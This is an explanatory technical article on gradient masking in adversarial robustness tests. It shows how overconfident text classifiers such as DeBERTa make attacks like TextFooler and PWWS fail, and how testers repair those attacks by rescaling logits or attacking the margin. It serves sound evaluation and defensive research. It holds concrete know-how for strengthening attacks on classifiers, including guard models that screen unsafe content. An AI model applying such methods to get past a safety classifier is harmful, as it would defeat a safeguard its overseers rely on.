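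The transferred score also does not measure the model's robustness. After Raina and colleagues repaired the direct attack by rescaling the model's logits, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 18.36%. A tester who noticed the reversal and reported the lower of the first two figures, 52.47%, would still have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by about 34 percentage points.

The result of a transfer attack depends heavily on the source model. Carlini and colleagues recommend a source as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data, such as the same model without its defence. They also suggest using examples that fool several source models. When Jin and colleagues transferred examples from a convolutional network to BERT, the examples did BERT little harm, but a failed transfer between such different models is weak evidence of robustness.

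Carlini and colleagues also want examples that the source model gets wrong with high confidence. Most word-substitution attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so their rewrites may only just fool the source model. Continuing the attack until the source model is, say, 90% confident in the wrong class should make the test more sensitive.

### Checks on the scores themselves

A tester can also look directly at the numbers that guide the search. Most are already in the attack's log, and checking them needs few or no extra queries.

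The first check is a histogram of the model's confidence in its predicted class, on original and attacked texts. Raina and colleagues report an average confidence on original reviews of 97.08% for the ordinary model and 99.97% for DDi-AT. Both averages would fall in the top bar on a linear scale from 0 to 1, so it is better to plot the distance from certainty, 1 − p, on a logarithmic scale, where they differ by a factor of about 100 (0.0292 against 0.0003).

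The difference between the models is clearer on attacked reviews, where average confidence fell to 86.04% for the ordinary model but only to 99.91% for DDi-AT. Scores can also be useless when confidence is very low. When Raina and colleagues deliberately made a two-class model underconfident, its average confidence was 50.00007% on original reviews and 50.00004% on attacked ones. A histogram of this kind is a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem, since a model may be very confident simply because the task is easy.

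The next number to check is the share of tied importance scores:

tied share = (words whose importance equals that of another word) / (words in the text)

It should be computed at the precision that the attack receives. With probabilities rounded to one decimal place, at least half the words in the six-word example would be tied. The attack software would then order the tied words arbitrarily, for example by their position in the sentence. Some ties are harmless, and the sources give no threshold, so an ordinary model on the same texts is again the natural comparison.

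Ties don't reveal random noise, which gives every word a different score. For that, compute the ranking several times on the same text and compare the orders, for example with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between a word's positions in two rankings without ties. ρ is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. If a second run on the six-word review swapped "tired" with "wooden" and "recite" with "actors", ρ would be 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. A model that does not randomise its answers should give 1 or very close to it. The test requires any cache in the attack software to be off, because a cache returns the stored answer and makes every model look stable.

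A final sign is a log that contains adversarial examples the attack found but did not return. Pintor and colleagues found that standard gradient attacks in four popular Python libraries returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In one evaluation this happened on 23% of the images. DeepWordBug can lose examples in the same way. In such cases the model's scores may be usable, and the fault is in how the attack keeps track of its results.

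### Attempts to measure masking directly

The warning signs are mostly yes-or-no tests. Gomes tried to quantify gradient masking so that testers could compare it between models, using image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The most successful measures are based on whether the gradient at the original image points in a useful direction.

One measure compares the change made by a one-step gradient attack, a, with the change made by a ten-step attack, b:

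cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the initial gradient was a good guide, the two changes point in roughly the same direction and the value is close to 1. If the longer attack had to move in a very different direction from the initial gradient, the value is close to 0. A related measure, collinearity, compares the changes after successive steps of the longer attack. The table shows the cosine similarity for some of the models, with accuracies at the smaller pixel limit.

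| Model | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step adversarial training | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Gradient clipping during training | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| One-step adversarial training, larger limit | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| No defence | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

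Among the defended models, the measure tracks the severity of the masking well. Published defences that showed no warning signs scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Gomes also tried other measures. The size of the gradient and the error of a linear approximation to the model both worked fairly well, but a measure based on the direction to the nearest decision boundary did not.

However, the undefended model in the bottom row scores as low as the worst case of masking, even though an ordinary many-step attack reduces its accuracy to zero. A low value means that the gradient changes direction quickly near the input. It suggests false robustness only when accuracy also stays high under an attack that looks strong.

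The validation is also a little circular, because Gomes judged the measures partly by how well they matched the gap between one-step and stronger attacks, and the cosine similarity compares a one-step attack with a stronger one. Values also vary between architectures, so each architecture needs a robust model as a reference.

The closest equivalent for text comes from Raina and colleagues, who compared word importance rankings between an ordinary classifier and a copy with its logits scaled up to make it overconfident. The copy predicts the same class as the original for every text, yet the average rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, with standard deviations across reviews of 0.24 and 0.26. This is good evidence of search disruption, but the method needs a version of the same model with usable scores, because two separately trained models may rank words differently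 even when neither disrupts the search.

Pintor and colleagues took a more practical route and automated six checks on gradient attacks. The checks look for:

- missing or zero gradients;
- a loss that jumps when the input barely changes;
- adversarial examples that the attack found and discarded;
- a search that was still improving when it stopped;
- examples that fool a stand-in model but not the target;
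- unlimited attacks that fail.

At least one check fired on each of seven image defences. The defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy under the original attacks, but 9% or less once the attacks were repaired. No check fired for an undefended network or for a sound adversarially trained model, which kept 48% accuracy. Most of the original evaluations were already known to be wrong when the defences were chosen, so these results show that the checks can detect familiar failures, but not how often they would detect new ones.

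### When no sign appears

Feature Scatter, the adversarial training method in the table above, shows that an attack can fail even when most of the signs are absent. In Gomes's results, the many-step attack beat the one-step attack, the unlimited attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the gradient-free attack came within half a point of the many-step one. Only the weak response to a larger budget and the much lower accuracy under AutoAttack looked suspicious.

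In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) examined this defence and a similar one, and found that both generally pass Athalye and colleagues' tests. They suspected label smoothing, which trains the model to have less than full confidence in the correct class. In their own experiment with one-step adversarial training, increasing only the smoothing raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 0% to about 75%.

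They then used a second model, free of masking, to guide the attack on the target. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, a standard attack with 100 steps left Feature Scatter at 42.0% accuracy, while the guided attack left it at 1.1% after 50 steps. The guided attack lowered the accuracy of two established adversarial training methods by only two or three points.

Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot prove that none remain. Carlini and colleagues say the items on their checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defences they knew of did not meet every item.

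A tester can go further by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for image classifiers in five steps:

1. Take a test image and sample two groups of altered copies, one well inside the perturbation limit and one exactly at it.
2. Run both groups through every layer of the model except the last.
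3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, and skip the image if it cannot do so perfectly.
4. Attack the new two-class model, starting from the original image. The copies at the limit are now known adversarial examples.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, to see whether the planted examples are too easy to find.

They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. This rescaling would matter for an overconfident text classifier, because a new last layer with moderate scores would remove the extreme scores that disrupt the search.

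The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failed test shows that the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defence may still work.

The test does not depend on gradients, so it could in principle work for word-substitution attacks. The inner group might consist of rewrites with one changed word, and the outer group of rewrites that use the whole word budget, all subject to the attack's normal constraints. Short texts may have too few distinct rewrites for this. The planted examples are also random samples and probably have many similar examples nearby, so an attack that finds them may still fail on a text where only one particular pair of substitutions would change the model's prediction.

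## How extreme confidence stops an attack

Most score-based attacks use only the probabilities that a classifier computes from its logits. When the predicted class has a probability of almost exactly 1 for nearly every text, the attack can no longer use these probabilities to choose edits, even though every edit still changes the logits.

### The arithmetic of saturation

The function that turns logits into probabilities, the softmax, can include a temperature T, the number by which the model first divides its logits. For logits l₁ to l_C, the probability of class c is

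p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

Classifiers normally run at T = 1. A lower temperature makes them more confident and a higher one makes them less confident. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

With two classes, the probability of the predicted class depends only on T and the margin m, the gap between the two logits:

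p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

The rate at which it changes with the margin is

dp/dm = p(1 − p) / T

When m/T is large, 1 − p shrinks exponentially, far faster than division by a small T can compensate. The probability then hardly reacts to the margin. Suppose that deleting one word from a review cuts the margin from 6 to 5:

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Exact drop | Drop in 32-bit arithmetic |
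|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5000015 | 0.50000125 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.6457 | 0.6225 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.9933 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 |

The zero in the bottom row comes from rounding. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores anything much closer to 1 than that as exactly 1. This happens once m/T exceeds about 17. In coarser number formats it happens at lower values, about 8 for standard 16-bit numbers and about 6 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. If an interface shows only four decimal places, the threshold is about 10.

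Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. In the bottom row, the probability of the wrong class rises from 9 × 10⁻²⁷ to 2 × 10⁻²², and 32-bit arithmetic can store both values. TextFooler detects no change because it measures the probability of the correct class. An attack that measured the probability of the wrong class would detect changes like this one until m/T reached about 87.

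### Why exact arithmetic would give no protection

With two classes, the probability rises strictly with the margin at every temperature. The word deletion or replacement that lowers the margin most therefore also lowers the probability most. In exact arithmetic, TextFooler would make the same edits at every temperature, so overconfidence would not protect a two-class model from it.

Raina and colleagues attribute the protection to the very noisy signal the attack receives, but they do not address this puzzle. The explanation below is an inference from the arithmetic, not one of their findings.

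Rounding is the most likely cause. The review "Wooden actors slowly recite tired jokes" had a 0.94 probability of being negative, which corresponds to a margin of 2.75. The table shows how 32-bit arithmetic affects its importance scores.

| Deleted word | Margin after deletion | Importance at T = 1 | Importance at T = 0.1 | Importance at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.0049 | 0 |
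| wooden | 1.27 | 0.16 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| slowly | 2.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| recite | 2.44 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| actors | 2.59 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| jokes | 2.94 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.1, four words tie, but the two that matter keep their ranks, and the attack still finds "Rigid actors slowly recite worn jokes". At T = 0.01, all six tie, so the ranking is arbitrary.

Extreme confidence disrupts the replacement step more. Replacing "tired" with "worn" cuts the margin from 2.75 to 0.58, but at T = 0.01 the attack receives a probability of 1 both before and after, so it keeps "tired". The same happens at every other word. If no single replacement changes the label, the attack reports failure after 31 queries, although a two-word adversarial example exists.

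Complete saturation reduces a greedy attack to trying each one-word replacement in the original text. The attack succeeds only if one of these replacements is enough to change the model's prediction. Unless a query limit stops the attack early, the word ranking makes little difference, since the attack works through the whole text anyway.

Temperature can also change an attack's choices without any rounding. For example, an attack might skip words whose importance is below 0.001. The drop of 0.0042 at T = 1 would pass that threshold, but the drop of 2 × 10⁻²² at T = 0.1 would not.

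PWWS ranks words by the product of two factors: how much the word's best synonym lowers the probability, and a weight based on how much replacing the word with an unknown token lowers it. The order of the products can change even when the order of each factor does not. Suppose the best synonym for word A lowers the probability by 0.20 and the best synonym for word B lowers it by 0.16. If replacing A and B with unknown tokens lowers the probability by 0.05 and 0.31, B's weight is e^0.26, or 1.30, times A's, and B comes first. As the model saturates, all four drops approach zero, the weights become nearly equal, and A comes first because its synonym has the larger effect. Only words with fairly similar synonym effects can swap places, so the damage to the ranking should be small.

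With more than two classes, the ranking itself depends on the temperature. Suppose deleting word A leaves logits of 4 for the correct class and 3 and −4 for the others, while deleting word B leaves 4, 2 and 2. At T = 1, the correct class has probability 0.73 without A and 0.79 without B, so A ranks higher. At T = 100, the probabilities are 0.343 and 0.338, so B ranks higher. For large T,

p_c ≈ (1/C) × (1 + (l_c − l̄) / T)

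where C is the number of classes and l̄ is the average of all the logits. The attack then favours edits that bring the correct class down to the average, when it needs edits that bring it below its strongest rival. A very low temperature has the opposite effect and makes the strongest rival dominate. So an underconfident model with many classes can mislead an attack even in exact arithmetic, whereas an overconfident one does so mainly through rounding.

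### Defensive distillation

Saturation first misled evaluations of image classifiers. Defensive distillation, the defence that Papernot and colleagues' transfer attack got around, trains two networks of the same size:

1. Train the first network with a high softmax temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
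3. Train the second network to reproduce these probabilities, again at temperature 100.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The last step causes the saturation. During training, the second network learns logits large enough to make up for the division by 100. Without the division, they are about 100 times too large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits for handwritten digits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

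In the original evaluation of defensive distillation, the success rate of an attack that altered a few pixels fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. Carlini and Wagner changed the attack to divide the logits by the temperature again before computing the softmax, and made two smaller changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had made the network no harder to attack.

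Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports that several earlier attacks failed because 32-bit rounding turned both the small probabilities and the gradients into zeros. A stronger attack on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100 showed almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network.

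Rescaling does not fix every attack, however. One version of the pixel attack used the logits directly, so saturated probabilities could not affect it, but it still failed. It gave a change in the logit of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the logit of the most likely class, and larger logits made this fault worse. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, also still failed after rescaling. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, had reported that distillation withstood this attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why rescaling made no difference.

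Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, showed that the problem does not depend on distillation. They considered the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, p_y is its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to produce this without changing any decision. In one published image defence, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

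### Saturation in an undefended model

A model can saturate because its task is easy. The networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had no defence. They classified ballot bubbles as filled or empty, and most were more than 99.9% accurate on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles.

The study examines two similar-looking marks. The network's logits for the first were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98, and the gradient was zero. Its logits for the second were 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of about 37, and the gradient was nonzero. In a two-class model, the gradient stays nonzero as long as the computer can store the wrong class's probability. That probability is about 10⁻¹⁶ at a margin of 37, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. At a margin of 98 it is far below 10⁻³⁸, where 32-bit numbers begin to lose precision, and the computed value was zero.

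A score-based attack that tracked the correct class's score would fail on both marks, because both margins exceed 17. Another network in the study, a small convolutional one, gave the correct class a probability of 1 and the wrong class about 10⁻²¹ on average across 500 empty bubbles. Yet none of the 500 produced a zero gradient at the start of the attack. A tester who checks a text classifier only for zero gradients could therefore pass a model whose scores are useless to TextFooler.

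The zero gradients badly distorted the robustness scores. The study trained one ResNet-20 on a collection that included ambiguous marks and attacked it with a many-step gradient method. Accuracy was 16.8% at the smallest pixel limit and rose to 64.4% when the attack could change the pixels without limit. When the attack used a loss based on the difference between the logits, accuracy was zero at every limit. Text tasks with cleanly separated classes might well produce similar margins, though the study did not test any.

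### Changing only the temperature of a text classifier

Raina and colleagues isolated the effect of confidence by changing only the temperature of trained text classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, on tweets labelled with one of six emotions, and on AG News items labelled with one of four topics. They made an overconfident copy of each classifier with a very low temperature and an underconfident copy with a very high one. For any given text, all three versions gave the same label. They ran attacks from the TextAttack library with its default settings.

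| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, underconfident copy | Accuracy, overconfident copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (2 classes) | BAE | 31.39% | 31.21% | 37.71% |
| | TextFooler | 17.82% | 20.98% | 54.35% |
| | PWWS | 20.42% | 25.17% | 59.29% |
| | DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 32.18% | 65.60% |
| Twitter Emotions (6 classes) | BAE | 30.17% | 29.63% | 30.62% |
| | TextFooler | 5.77% | 6.78% | 16.62% |
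| | PWWS | 11.80% | 15.22% | 28.85% |
| | DeepWordBug | 8.32% | 14.68% | 31.03% |
| AG News (4 classes) | BAE | 78.46% | 81.08% | 85.71% |
| | TextFooler | 31.63% | 59.17% | 84.79% |
| | PWWS | 42.25% | 70.79% | 88.21% |
| | DeepWordBug | 46.21% | 75.71% | 88.17% |

On film reviews, the overconfident copy's accuracy under TextFooler was 36.5 points higher than the ordinary model's. The copy is no more robust, because any rewrite that fools one version fools the other. Overconfidence also raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa and from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT.

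The results across attacks and datasets fit the idea that, with saturation, an attack can succeed only when replacing a single word changes the prediction. TextFooler still succeeded on 39% of the film reviews that the overconfident copy classified correctly, compared with 80% for the ordinary model. BAE's success rate fell much less, probably because its replacements can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so one is more often enough. The emotion of a tweet often depends on one word, which would explain why TextFooler still succeeded on most of the tweets. News items usually contain several clues to their topic, and TextFooler's success rate on them fell from 66% to under 10%.

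Counting the words changed in each successful attack would test this explanation. If it is correct, nearly all successes on a saturated model should involve a single changed word, while many on the ordinary model should involve several.

The low correlations between the ordinary and overconfident models' word rankings, 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, also suggest rounding as a cause. In exact arithmetic, TextFooler's correlation would have been 1. PWWS's correlation is almost the same as TextFooler's, so the way PWWS combines probabilities probably does little to lower it. The standard deviations across reviews, 0.24 and 0.26, are close to the 0.23 expected by chance for unrelated rankings of 20 words. The two models' rankings probably matched on the few words whose effects were still visible after rounding and were more or less random for the rest.

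Underconfidence had much less effect on film reviews, and rounding can explain this too. The underconfident copy's average confidence was 50.00007%, which implies a temperature of roughly one or two million. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a typical review was about 12 of these steps above the decision boundary. Twelve steps are enough to show large differences between words but not small ones, whereas most texts on the overconfident copy probably had no steps at all.

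On AG News, underconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler by 27.5 points. With four classes, a high temperature makes the attack target the average logit instead of the strongest rival class, which may partly explain the gain. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was small on the six-class tweets. News items also tend to be longer than tweets, so each word probably has a smaller effect on the output, and a coarse scale hides more of these small effects.

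Logits that are too small can also weaken an attack, as happened with an image defence called geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) reports that multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. Giving the attack many more steps had made little difference. In Croce and Hein's formula, each wrong class counts in proportion to its probability, so larger logits probably focused the gradient on the most probable wrong class.

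The same multiplication weakened the attack on models trained with two other methods. Measured accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61% for standard adversarial training and from 46.79% to 68.63% for a variant called friendly adversarial training. A tester therefore can't correct every model with the same factor.

### How training can cause overconfidence by accident

These effects can occur without anyone deliberately lowering the temperature. They were a side effect of DDi-AT, the adversarial training method from the transfer test in the previous section. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to gradient normalisation. The training gradient shows how to change the model's weights rather than the input, and gradient normalisation divides it by its length so that it has the same length for every batch of training texts.

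Gradient clipping shortens a gradient only if it is longer than a set limit. For DDi-AT, average confidence on attacked film reviews was 99.91% with normalisation, 86.12% with clipping and 86.16% with neither. For ordinary training, the figures were 99.93%, 86.74% and 86.04%. Normalisation and clipping both shorten long gradients, but only normalisation lengthens short ones, so the overconfidence must come from the lengthening.

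A likely reason is that normalisation gives easy batches as much influence on training as difficult ones. Without it, a batch that the model already classifies confidently and correctly has a small loss and a small gradient, so it has little influence. The model can always reduce the loss on easy texts a little further by making its logits larger, so with normalisation the logits keep growing. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) describes a related process in image models, which can correct an error on an attacked image by enlarging their weights instead of changing their direction. If the weights grow without end, the gradients that an attack needs can vanish.

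Raina and colleagues also added normalisation to ordinary training and to two other kinds of adversarial training, PGD and ASCC. PGD training perturbs word vectors with a many-step gradient attack, and ASCC restricts the perturbations to mixtures of synonyms' vectors. The table shows accuracy on film reviews under two of the attacks.

| Training method | TextFooler, without normalisation | TextFooler, with normalisation | DeepWordBug, without normalisation | DeepWordBug, with normalisation |
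|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 47.22% | 20.11% | 59.10% |
| PGD | 19.92% | 58.02% | 26.05% | 67.02% |
| ASCC | 15.13% | 54.32% | 26.80% | 67.43% |

ASCC did slightly worse against TextFooler than ordinary training without normalisation, but appeared three times as robust with it. A researcher who compared normalised ASCC with unnormalised ordinary training would probably have attributed the gain to ASCC's perturbations. Recalibrating the models before the attack removed nearly all the robustness that normalisation had appeared to add.

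A high training temperature can have a similar effect, as it did in defensive distillation. Raina and colleagues trained a classifier at temperature 200, with normalisation but without distillation, and ran it at temperature 1. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.62%. Part of that gain remained after recalibration.

The size of the illusion can vary widely between training runs. In DDi-AT's usual configuration, which uses three attacked versions of each text and three attack steps, accuracy under DeepWordBug averaged 66.73% with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five versions and five steps, it averaged 54.00% with a standard deviation of 26 points. Probably only some of the runs in the second configuration had saturated, so a tester should check the confidence of every trained copy, not just one per method.

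## Recalibrating the model before attacking it

A saturated classifier still computes useful logits, so a tester can often repair the attack's search by first dividing them by a temperature. Testers usually choose this temperature by calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

### The procedure

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to calibrate a trained neural network, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Raina and colleagues turned it into a check on robustness scores:

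1. Run the model on labelled validation texts, store the logits, and find the temperature Tₐ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; T), where yᵢ is the correct class of text xᵢ.
2. Divide the model's logits by Tₐ and attack this rescaled model.
3. Give the adversarial examples to the original model and count how many it gets wrong.

The negative log-likelihood is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability, and very large when the model is confident and wrong. An overconfident model's mistakes therefore increase it sharply, and the fit raises the temperature to reduce it. The first step needs only one query per validation text, because the tester can try any number of temperatures on the stored logits.

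Suppose a developer runs the classifier from the earlier example at a temperature of 0.01. For the six-word review "Wooden actors slowly recite tired jokes", the margin becomes 275 instead of 2.75, and the attack receives a probability of exactly 1. If the fitted temperature Tₐ is 100, the margin returns to 2.75 and the probability to 0.94. The attack again finds "Rigid actors slowly recite worn jokes" after 15 queries.

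The examples carry over to the original model because rescaling keeps the logits in the same order, so it never changes a label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) makes the same point about guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. With a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling cannot create or remove a label change between a text and its paraphrase.

Other thresholds need converting. If a filter blocks texts at a probability of 0.9 or more, the equivalent threshold after dividing the logits by 2 is 0.75. The third step of the procedure catches such mistakes with one query per example.

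### Searching for the temperature that helps the attack most

The temperature that best fits clean texts may not be the one that helps the attack most. Raina and colleagues' stronger variant therefore minimises adversarial accuracy directly:

Q(T) = share of validation texts still classified correctly after an attack at temperature T

Q(T) has no usable gradient, so they search with Brent's method. It narrows an interval around the lowest point and fits a parabola to the values found so far to choose the next temperature to try. Their code first runs the DeepWordBug attack at temperatures 1 and 10. It then runs up to ten steps of Brent's method, searching between 1 and 1,000,000 if accuracy was lower at 10, and between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 otherwise.

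That comes to about 15 attacks on the whole validation set. The Rotten Tomatoes validation set has about 1,070 film reviews, so the search attacks roughly 16,000 texts, whereas the simple fit needs one query per review. Raina and colleagues recommend running at least the simple fit in every robustness evaluation. They add that the owner of an online model is more likely to notice and block the search's many similar queries.

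A tester who reuses the code should probably search over the logarithm of the temperature. For an overconfident model, the published version's middle starting point is a temperature of about 500,000, which would make a model with ordinary logits extremely underconfident. On a logarithmic scale, the middle would be 1,000.

With two classes, the temperature search should improve little on a successful fit. TextFooler makes the same edits at any temperature that keeps the differences between scores detectable, so Q(T) should have a wide, flat bottom. The search is more useful when there are more classes or when the fit has failed.

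### What recalibration revealed

The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa classifiers on Rotten Tomatoes under two attacks, before rescaling and after rescaling with each method of choosing the temperature. A dash means that Raina and colleagues give no figure.

| Model | TextFooler, no rescaling | TextFooler, fitted | TextFooler, searched | DeepWordBug, no rescaling | DeepWordBug, fitted | DeepWordBug, searched |
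|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 17.80% | – | 20.11% | 20.05% | – |
| Overconfident copy | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% | 21.06% |
| Underconfident copy | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% | 32.18% | 31.52% | 21.98% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% | 66.73% | 22.89% | 22.28% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% | – | 67.02% | 25.74% | – |

DDi-AT's apparent advantage under TextFooler almost vanished, and the remaining half-point is well within the 3-point spread between training runs. The overconfident copy returned to exactly 17.82%, which supports the idea that rounding had caused its apparent robustness. Under DeepWordBug, the figures did not return exactly to the ordinary model's, probably because the attack's typos are random.

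Rescaling might make attacks stronger against any model, so Raina and colleagues also recalibrated the ordinary model and four adversarially trained ones, all trained without gradient normalisation. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points under any attack, apart from one published figure that repeats the model's clean accuracy and is evidently a copying error. PGD training kept its small advantage over ordinary training under DeepWordBug, with 26.10% accuracy compared with 20.05%.

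The results for ASCC, the synonym-based method that looked three times as robust with gradient normalisation, may also contain a copying error. After recalibration, the published figures for ASCC with normalisation match those for ASCC without normalisation to two decimal places, including the spreads. Separately trained models are very unlikely to produce such a close match, so the ASCC result deserves less weight than the others.

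Recalibration can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Raina and colleagues varied the number of attack steps used in DDi-AT training, with three attacked versions of each text, and measured accuracy under PWWS:

| Attack steps in training | Accuracy, no rescaling | Accuracy, fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |

A developer who relied on the unscaled figures would have chosen three steps, the least robust setting. With seven steps, the recalibrated model stayed about 11 points above the ordinary model's 20.42%, so DDi-AT may give some real protection when its training attack is strong enough.

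### When the fit itself fails

The simple fit did not calibrate the underconfident copy, whose average confidence on clean reviews was 50.00007% before the fit and 50.00004% after it. A tester who saw only the 21.89% result under TextFooler might have concluded that this model was slightly more robust than the ordinary one.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the temperature is hard to fit because the value needed lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. A more basic reason may be that the loss is nearly flat at a temperature of 1. The logits were so small that a typical margin was about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the slope of the loss there about 10⁻⁶. At their learning rate of 0.01, 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent would move the temperature by only about 0.00005, but it had to fall to around one-millionth.

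A grid search avoids this problem. The negative log-likelihood is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global one. The tester can try powers of ten for T on the stored logits and then refine the search around the best one.

The fit also fails if the model classifies every validation text correctly. With no mistakes to penalise, more confidence always lowers the loss, so the best temperature goes to zero. This could easily happen on a very simple task, or if the tester fitted the temperature on training data. The tester then needs the temperature search or an attack that uses the margin.

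Whichever method testers use, they should compare average confidence with accuracy on clean validation texts after the fit. For the overconfident copy, the fit lowered confidence to 90.36%, close to its accuracy of 88.96%. For DDi-AT, confidence after the fit was 90.13% and accuracy was 87.90%. The share of tied importance scores should also fall to about the level of an ordinary model.

This direct comparison is safer than the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of texts with similar confidence. Raina and colleagues report an error of 48.82% for the ordinary model, which had an average confidence of 97.08% and an accuracy of 88.96%. With those figures, the error could be at most about 14% under the standard definition, so the software probably measured something else.

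A fitted temperature at the edge of the permitted range is another warning sign. *Guarding the Meaning* lists a temperature of exactly 5.0000 for one guard model, whose calibration error was still 0.18. The temperature search had probably hit its upper limit.

Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which in its multi-class form can scale and shift each class's logit separately, but it was unstable. For the underconfident copy, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 20.98% to 70.33%, with a spread of 18 points between runs. For DDi-AT, accuracy fell to 38.77%, with a spread of 32 points, so Platt scaling probably removed the illusion in only some runs.

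Shifting each logit separately can change their order, so an example that fools the rescaled model may not fool the original. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the average accuracy of a group of similar ones. All texts in a group then get the same score, which brings back the ties that the tester wanted to remove.

### Attacking the margin instead

A tester who can read the logits can skip calibration and attack the margin. Image researchers have long done this with the Carlini-Wagner loss. In its untargeted form, the attack minimises

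max(z_y − max z_i, −κ)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, max z_i is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and κ sets how far the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the gradient 100 times longer but leaves its direction the same.

AutoAttack, a standard set of image attacks, also uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which the attack maximises:

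DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The division cancels any common factor, so the scale of the logits has no effect. With only two classes there is no third logit, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used only the numerator.

That alone exposed a completely false result. A ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty ballot bubbles kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack at every pixel limit, and even with no limit. With the margin loss, its accuracy fell to 50% at a limit of 64/255 and to zero without a limit. On CaiT, an image model without zero gradients, the two losses gave almost identical results, which serves as a control.

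Researchers still use AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ran the full set of attacks on its image models and found that the others added nothing to the two main gradient attacks, which is consistent with no gradient masking.

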